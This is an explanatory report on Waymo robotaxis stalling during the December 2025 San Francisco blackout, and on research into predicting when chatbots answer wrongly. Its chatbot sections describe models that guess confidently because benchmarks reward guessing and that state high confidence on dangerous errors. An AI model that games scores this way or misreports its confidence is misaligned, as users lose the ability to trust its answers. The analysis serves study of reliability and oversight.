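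### From the fire to the suspension of service

The power cut began with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation. According to the utility's timeline, the outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant only sends advice, and the car usually proceeds after receiving it.

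Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours of the power cut. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at 5:55 pm and restored most of it the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from soon after the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of these requests, though outside experts quoted by Axios first suspected that the cars had lost their phone connection to the assistants.

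### Where the company and the city disagree

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describe these events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

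A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned the company on 2 March 2026. City agencies had also sent the regulator their own records, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city and the company disagree on several points.

| | Waymo | City agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Early afternoon | No notable trouble at dark signals | A Waymo blocked traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm |
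| Cars that people had to retrieve | 62, by its own staff or tow trucks | At least 63 |
| Cars that first responders moved | Two | At least four |
| End of the disruption | Reported obstructions cleared before 7 pm | Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm |

Both statements about the early afternoon may be true, since the car near the substation may not have been waiting at a dark signal. The number of retrievals is hardly in dispute. Waymo said in its filing that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 stops ended in a retrieval.

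The length of the stops matters more, because the 96% could include both a three-minute stop and an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFMTA reports that one stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

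SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork.

### When a car should ask for help

A system defers when it hands a case to a person instead of acting on its own answer. The simplest rule is to act when confidence is at or above a threshold t and to defer otherwise. Researchers call this selective prediction. Raising t usually lowers the error rate on the cases the system handles alone, but also leaves fewer of them.

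In a hypothetical example, a fleet makes 10,000 crossings. Its software assigns 99.9% confidence to its judgment of the crossing in 8,000 cases, 99% in 1,500 and 90% in 500. If these figures are well calibrated, the software will be wrong in about 8 cases in the first group, 15 in the second and 50 in the third.

| Rule | Crossings handled alone | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate | Requests for help |
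|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 10,000 | 73 | 0.73% | 0 |
| Ask below 95% confidence | 9,500 | 23 | 0.24% | 500 |
| Ask below 99.5% confidence | 8,000 | 8 | 0.10% | 2,000 |

If the assistants are always right, the first 500 requests prevent 50 wrong decisions, or one for every ten requests. The next 1,500 prevent only 15, or one for every hundred.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs and what it costs to wait. A car with confidence c should ask when

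(1 − c) × cost of a mistake > cost of waiting

Suppose a mistake is as bad as 1,000 minutes of waiting. The car should then ask whenever its confidence is below 99.8% if an answer takes two minutes, but only below 97% if it takes 30 minutes. A threshold chosen for an ordinary day is therefore too high once a long queue has formed, and waiting does even more harm if the car is blocking an ambulance.

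### What conformal prediction guarantees

A confidence threshold works as intended only if the confidence is reliable. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Waymo's filing does not describe how its cars decide when to ask, so the following example shows only how such a rule could work.

Engineers collect 99 crossings that they did not use in training and for which they know the right answer, "go" or "wait". They score each crossing as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. They call the 90th smallest score q. At a new crossing, the software lists every answer whose score would be at most q. If the list has exactly one answer, the car acts on it. Otherwise, it requests human help.

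If the new crossing comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is on the list. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, q is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

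This holds even for a poorly calibrated model. A worse model simply produces longer lists, so the car asks more often.

The guarantee covers all crossings together, including those where the car requests help, so the error rate can be higher at the crossings the car handles alone. Suppose the software lists both answers at 20 of 100 crossings and one answer at the other 80. Listing both answers always includes the right one, so any misses are among the 80. Ten misses would be within the guarantee, but the car would be wrong at 12.5% of the crossings it handled alone.

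The guarantee also requires the new cases to resemble the past ones in a specific sense. They must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Crossings recorded on ordinary days might not be exchangeable with crossings in a blackout, when crowded streets make other drivers less likely to take turns. Even if the condition held, the guarantee would limit only how often the right answer is missing, not how many cars ask for help within the same hour.

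### Hundreds of requests at once

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose robotaxis send a request at 5% of the dark signals they cross, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. At 20 crossings an hour, they send one request, which takes two minutes of an assistant's time. At 7,000 crossings an hour, they send 350 requests, which take 700 minutes and require 12 assistants.

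If only ten assistants are free, they can answer 300 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 50 an hour. After three hours, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits about half an hour for a reply. Waiting cars also add to the congestion, which makes other crossings harder to judge and may lead to more requests.

Waymo's cars made their 7,000 crossings over a longer period than in this example, so requests must have been more frequent, answers must have taken longer, or fewer assistants must have been free. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. If that is the total staff and each person works 40 hours a week, about 17 would be on duty at a time, on average, for all of Waymo's cities.

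Planning for average demand is adequate when cars need help independently of one another. If 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in a given two-minute period, eight need help on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 20 assistants would nearly always be enough. But if the chance is 0.5% in 99 periods out of 100 and 50.5% in the remaining one, when the power fails, the average is still eight, although about four cars need help in a normal period and about 404 in a blackout.

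The general formula for N cars, each with a chance p of needing help, is

variance of the number of requests = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars. It is zero when the cars are independent and 0.25 in the blackout example, which raises the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 40. Data from a single car would not reveal this, because in both cases the car needs help 1% of the time.

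Each car had therefore met a situation that Waymo had built it to handle, but the company had not prepared for so many cars to need help at once. Unlike the image classifiers that gave high confidence scores to unfamiliar pictures, Waymo's cars did give warnings, but they gave more than its staff could answer. The conditions in which such a service can operate depend on how many staff are free to help, as well as on the roads and the weather.

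### Could Waymo have foreseen it?

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" in a filing, but Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", as Smart Cities Dive reports. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time. She wants rules on how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

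Waymo was in a good position to predict the effect of the fire, though nobody could have predicted its date. The company knew how often its cars asked for help at dark signals, how long replies took and how many assistants it had. It could have used these figures to estimate the effect of a blackout covering a third of the city. It also had a warning about its hotline from an emergency on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo five times without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

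### Was stopping the safer failure?

A car that wrongly enters an intersection may kill somebody, while one that waits too long usually causes only delay. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes a debate in which some people asked whether the cars were so wrong to be cautious when human drivers also behave chaotically in a blackout. The argument is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but much weaker for a car in the path of an ambulance, and it does not justify stopping in an intersection when the car could pull over.

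William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars for a different reason. In Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted *San Francisco Chronicle* article, he argues that they could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them proceed without human confirmation. Waymo says that they crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, but this may not show that they could safely do without confirmation, because some of those crossings may have had it, and the ones that prompted a request were probably harder than the rest. Even if all 7,000 crossings had been independent and unassisted, the rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as one in about 2,300.

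Waymo's crash record supports its general caution. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company said at the hearing that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in the city than human drivers. The figure is the company's own and depends on how it estimates the human crash rate for comparable driving. Serious crashes are also rare, so a few more or fewer could change the percentage noticeably.

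Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined crash reports that Waymo sent to federal regulators between August 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the blackout. It counted 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos, regardless of fault, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which would make the rate fewer than 0.8 such crashes per million miles. In one reported crash, an SUV trying to drive around a Waymo hit a pickup truck, which then fell more than 15 feet from the road.

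These figures measure crashes, so they do not count a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything. Measures of ordinary service would barely change either. Waymo said in its filing that it provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. At 20,000 a day, that would be 7.3 million a year, so even if each of the 1,593 stops had ruined a separate trip, only 0.02% of the year's trips would have failed. Robotaxis can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still make an emergency worse. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

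### The software change

Waymo now marks the area of a blackout in its system and sends this information to the cars, so that they ask for confirmation less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Asking less often makes sense because a signal that looks dark is more likely to be off when the whole district has no power. Judging what other drivers will do is still difficult, and the filing gives no estimate of how many more mistakes the cars might make with fewer human checks.

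At the hearing, Waymo took responsibility for its poor communication and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added or when it would have enough. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute call with a state law that requires companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. The law was due to take effect in July 2026. Mahmood also objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference.

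The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had at first refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later.

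### Fireworks, construction zones and floods in 2026

The best-documented failures later in 2026 show that one event could still strand many cars at once. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Information about power cuts would not have helped. Because these failures did not involve dark traffic signals, they are weak evidence on whether the software change works in a blackout.

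On other occasions, the cars kept going when they should have stopped. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones, and that the federal road safety regulator found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California temporarily banned Waymo from freeways in November, citing an "imminent hazard", after three of its cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. Making cars less hesitant would not prevent failures like these, and could make them more common if done too widely.

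The next day, 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* adds that Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 am. Fewer cars on the road should mean fewer requests and obstructions, but some of the remaining cars still ended up in the floodwater.

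Waymo paused its service before the next storm instead of waiting for cars to get stuck. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the pause on Sunday 22 November and stopped service at 4 am the next day, because forecasters expected severe rain and unusually high tides. This is deferral for a whole fleet, based on a weather forecast instead of each car's confidence. It prevents a sudden rush of requests but leaves passengers without the service. It also depends on advance warning, which a substation fire or an earthquake does not give.

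## Predicting when a chatbot will be wrong: users, the model itself and outside predictors

A Waymo car could request help from a remote assistant when it had low confidence about a dark traffic signal. A chatbot usually just answers, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. The user can go by experience with earlier answers, software can derive a confidence score from the model itself, or a separate program can predict from the question alone whether the model will succeed. All three methods forecast validity, which here means whether a particular answer will be right.

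### What people infer from earlier answers

Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard physics problem reasonably expects that colleague to manage school arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people apply this reasoning to language models. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates on questions from 79 tasks.

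For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, learning whether a model had answered one correctly didn't change anyone's expectations about the other, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs where a change seemed likely. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates, with an AUC of 0.81. Based on BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another random question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. For example, if a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people learn little about how it will do on advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer makes them more doubtful.

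It is reasonable to expect a person who answers one question correctly to answer a similar one correctly, but this expectation can fail for language models. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about who was playing where after several footballers swapped positions, then got an almost identically worded one wrong.

A stronger model can therefore give its users worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models can do arithmetic, and one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might give the weaker model only arithmetic and trust the stronger one with all three subjects. With 100 questions on each subject, the weaker model gets all 100 of its questions right, while the stronger one gets only 200 of 300 right, even though it is at least as good as the weaker model on every question.

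To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. Each question contributed

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average so that 1 was the best possible score. A given α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

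GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. Nearly all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model got wrong, so for every model, people's estimated confidence that it would get those questions right averaged a little over 60%. The models differed by only one or two percentage points, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more than the other models did, and better evidence that seeing one earlier answer did not help people foresee any model's failures.

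### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether users could avoid wrong answers by asking only easy questions. They gave tasks involving addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing to 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

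All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so a person's sense of difficulty helped somewhat to predict errors. But the models were unreliable even on the easiest questions, where no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The only exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

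Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so people did not rely on them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and users who had seen this did not expect a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92". Early models also often avoided questions, for instance by not answering. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions.

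These findings describe models from 2023 and earlier, and easy questions have since become much safer. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 98.9% on an undemanding benchmark of date arithmetic. It scored only 89.0% on TimeQA, another undemanding benchmark, so low difficulty still did not guarantee a correct answer. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports almost perfect scores for recent models on multiple-choice questions. Their remaining errors were mostly on questions that required probability calculations or concerned changing scientific knowledge. A doctor who knows this can check those answers more carefully.

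Higher accuracy doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to foresee. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 online test by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a user who has checked 50 answers has seen about one error, too few to reveal a pattern.

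### How an answer's wording affects belief

People also judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the answers and explanations. The readers' expected calibration error was much higher than the models' on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

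Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The model's probabilities thus contained useful information that its text did not convey. If a model is 60% confident of one answer and 95% confident of another but explains both in three fluent paragraphs, a reader has little reason to trust one more than the other.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

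Software can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, the software can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but the result is the model's confidence in one exact wording. Suppose a model gives "Queens, New York" a probability of 50% as Feynman's birthplace and "New York City" 45%. Neither wording gets more than 50%, although the model assigns a total probability of 95% to his having been born in the city.

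A user can also ask the chatbot how confident it is, as a percentage, even when the company does not reveal token probabilities. But the chatbot generates its answer to this question the same way it generates any other text, so the percentage may not match the token probabilities behind the original answer.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers agree, the estimated confidence is 70%. Grouping solves the problem of different wordings, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computing. The method also misses consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times appears completely confident.

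Asking a different company's chatbot may not help with such errors either. In the medical genetics study, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The study suggests they may have learned the same false associations or trained on overlapping data, but it could not establish the cause.

*PredictaBoard* cites work by Pawitan and Holmes, who found that different measures of a model's confidence were poorly correlated and only partly indicated whether an answer was right. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, makes such measures less reliable.

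### Stated confidence in recent models

Tests on medical questions suggest that stated confidence remains a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports an accuracy of 78.8% for ChatGPT-5 after a correction for lucky guesses. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither reliably different from zero. However, the test was small enough that even ChatGPT-4's correlation of 0.18 was not statistically significant, so the newer models' confidence could still have been slightly informative.

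*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that larger models' stated confidence generally matched their accuracy more closely, but that the match varied between models and medical specialties. A highly accurate model could still be overconfident. Most of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were also overconfident on airline tasks.

Models can also report high confidence when they make serious errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested somewhat older models that explained radiology reports to patients and rated their own confidence out of 10. Among the errors that threatened patients' safety, 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's and 100% of Grok's came with a rating of 8 or more. Treating ratings below 8 as warnings would therefore have caught none of Grok's dangerous errors. For the other two models,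 the value of such a warning also depends on how often good explanations were rated 8 or more. If Claude had given 99% of its good explanations a rating that high, for example, a lower rating would have been a strong warning.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations originate in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has little information from which to learn a birthday that appears only once in the training text. The researchers estimate that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

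A model could still say that it does not know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. If p is the chance that a guess is right and c is the number of points an error costs, the expected score from answering is

p − c × (1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so a model should answer only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). Vafa and colleagues used the same threshold for people, with α in place of c.

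| Points lost for an error | Expected score from a guess at 60% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | +0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the version that guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. They think a few separate hallucination tests would achieve little while most tests still rewarded guessing.

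In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns zero and an error loses one, it averages −0.51 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04. If an error loses three points, the averages are −2.01 and −0.56. A program that declined every question would average zero, which is better than both models under either penalty.

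A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the expected gain from answering is 0.6 points based on the model's confidence, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.6 points. New grading rules will not stop such a model from guessing unless training also improves its confidence estimates. The results on neurology questions suggest that this may be difficult.

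Developers also face pressures other than benchmarks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues attribute the fact that chatbots decline to answer less often partly to developers trying to build models that are "never evasive". Users may prefer a chatbot that always offers an answer, especially when they can easily check it. A programmer who runs a suggested line of code loses only a few seconds if it fails, but a chatbot needs to be much more confident before answering a nurse's question about a dose. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions partly addresses this difference, because a model could learn to guess for the programmer and decline to answer the nurse when it is unsure.

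### Forecasting from the question alone

An outside predictor, or assessor, forecasts before a model runs whether the model will answer a question correctly. To build one, researchers give the model thousands of questions with known answers and record which ones it gets right. They then train a classifier to predict success from the text of the question. The assessor's input doesn't include the model's answer, so fluent wording in the answer can't affect the forecast. With its forecast, users can also avoid running a model that will probably fail.

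Simple assessors perform poorly. For *PredictaBoard*, researchers trained 12 kinds of assessor for each of 41 language models, using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Most did about as well as chance, and the best had AUCs of around 0.7. The assessors did worse on a second benchmark that was not used in their training.

The study also measured the share of questions a user could let a model answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. Models score higher on this measure when they are both accurate and predictable, so a model that always fails scores zero. At a 20% limit, the best combinations of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. The share fell sharply at limits of 10% and 5%, and it was close to zero at stricter limits, which matter most in dangerous uses.

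A new model normally needs a new assessor, which requires thousands of new test results. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes a single general assessor trained on the results of many earlier models. Its inputs describe the question and record which of about 100 reference questions the model being assessed got right. A new model therefore only has to answer those 100 questions, although the assessor still depends on thousands of answers from earlier models.

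In one experiment, the researchers trained the assessor on OpenAI's older models and used it to predict the results of four versions of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of questions, it did almost as well as assessors trained on each version's answers to the full set of questions. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. But on new kinds of tasks, most forecasts were poor, even those of the assessors trained on the full set. They suggest that the models themselves may be hard to predict, but acknowledge that better descriptions of the questions might help.

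### Scoring the demands of a question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 scales to describe what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

A well-known puzzle about false beliefs shows how the scales work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, one has to understand that she doesn't know Anne moved it. The researchers suggest rating the puzzle 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

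They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings of a sample largely agreed with ratings by five of the researchers. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain results that seem contradictory. One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark whose typical question has demands of 0 to 2 on those scales, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who had seen only the first score would have expected a much higher score on the second.

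To predict whether individual answers would be correct, the researchers trained a random forest for each model. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which makes a forecast by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. The inputs were the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared this method with a fine-tuned Llama model that used the question's text, and with a random forest that used standard numerical descriptions of the words. The study's 2025 preprint gives average AUCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

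| Information used for the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical descriptions of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but they worsened less on new ones. They were also much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. The other two methods had probably learned in part to recognise particular benchmarks, whereas a demand for logical reasoning means much the same in any benchmark.

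OpenAI's o1 got about 16% of all the questions wrong. Demand-based forecasts of its success had an AUC of 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. To estimate roughly what this difference means for a user, suppose the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the user withholds from o1 the fifth of questions with the lowest forecast chance of a correct answer. The error rate on the remaining questions would fall from 16% to about 8% on familiar tasks, but only to about 12% on new benchmarks.

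Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This may overstate the result, since the figure matches the method's AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks (0.88), while its AUC on new tasks was 0.85. AUC also differs from the percentage of forecasts that are right. A forecaster who always predicted success for GPT-4o would be right on 71% of the questions but have an AUC of only 0.5.

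GPT-4o rates each question on one scale at a time, so forecasting a single answer can take more computing than asking the chatbot. The researchers report that six of the scales give nearly as good a forecast as all of them, and using only those six takes less computing. The method has so far covered only questions with an objectively correct answer, and few of them were hard enough to challenge the best models. The researchers attribute part of the decline on new benchmarks to this shortage of hard questions and to the limited variety of their 63 tasks.

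Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a model's own uncertainty estimates are no better than outside assessors' predictions, but they base this on earlier work, not a direct comparison on these questions. The two methods also suit different purposes. A company can use an assessor to choose a model before paying for an answer, then use disagreement among several answers to detect problems that were not apparent from the question. Combining the methods might work better than using either alone.

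### Relying on a chatbot too much or too little

Even a good forecast helps only if it changes what people do. Users can over-rely on a chatbot by accepting wrong answers, or under-rely on it by rejecting right ones. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, the user has over-relied on it 15 times and under-relied on it five times.

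A general warning that chatbots make mistakes can reduce over-reliance by making people doubt every answer. Suppose a user accepts 15 wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejects five right ones (under-reliance). If the warning made the user more suspicious, they might accept only five wrong answers but reject 25 right ones. This is an improvement if accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, but not if the two are equally harmful. A warning can help in both cases only if it appears mainly on wrong answers.

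Steyvers and colleagues reworded the models' explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the models' internal confidence. Readers' confidence then came closer to the models' accuracy, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In an experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so small differences in wording may matter.

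Showing users an AI system's confidence does not always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of an AI system. Participants who saw the system's confidence followed its advice more often when the confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate. A warning that the system may be wrong helps only if the user can find a better answer, and participants often had difficulty with the same cases as the system.

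Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that do this, for example by requiring people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, so a company competing for users may hesitate to adopt them.

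Outside predictors can also cause over-reliance. *PredictaBoard* warns that people may mistake a safer system for a completely safe one. In the o1 example, a user who stopped checking the answers that passed the filter would still accept about 12 wrong answers in every 100 on a new benchmark.
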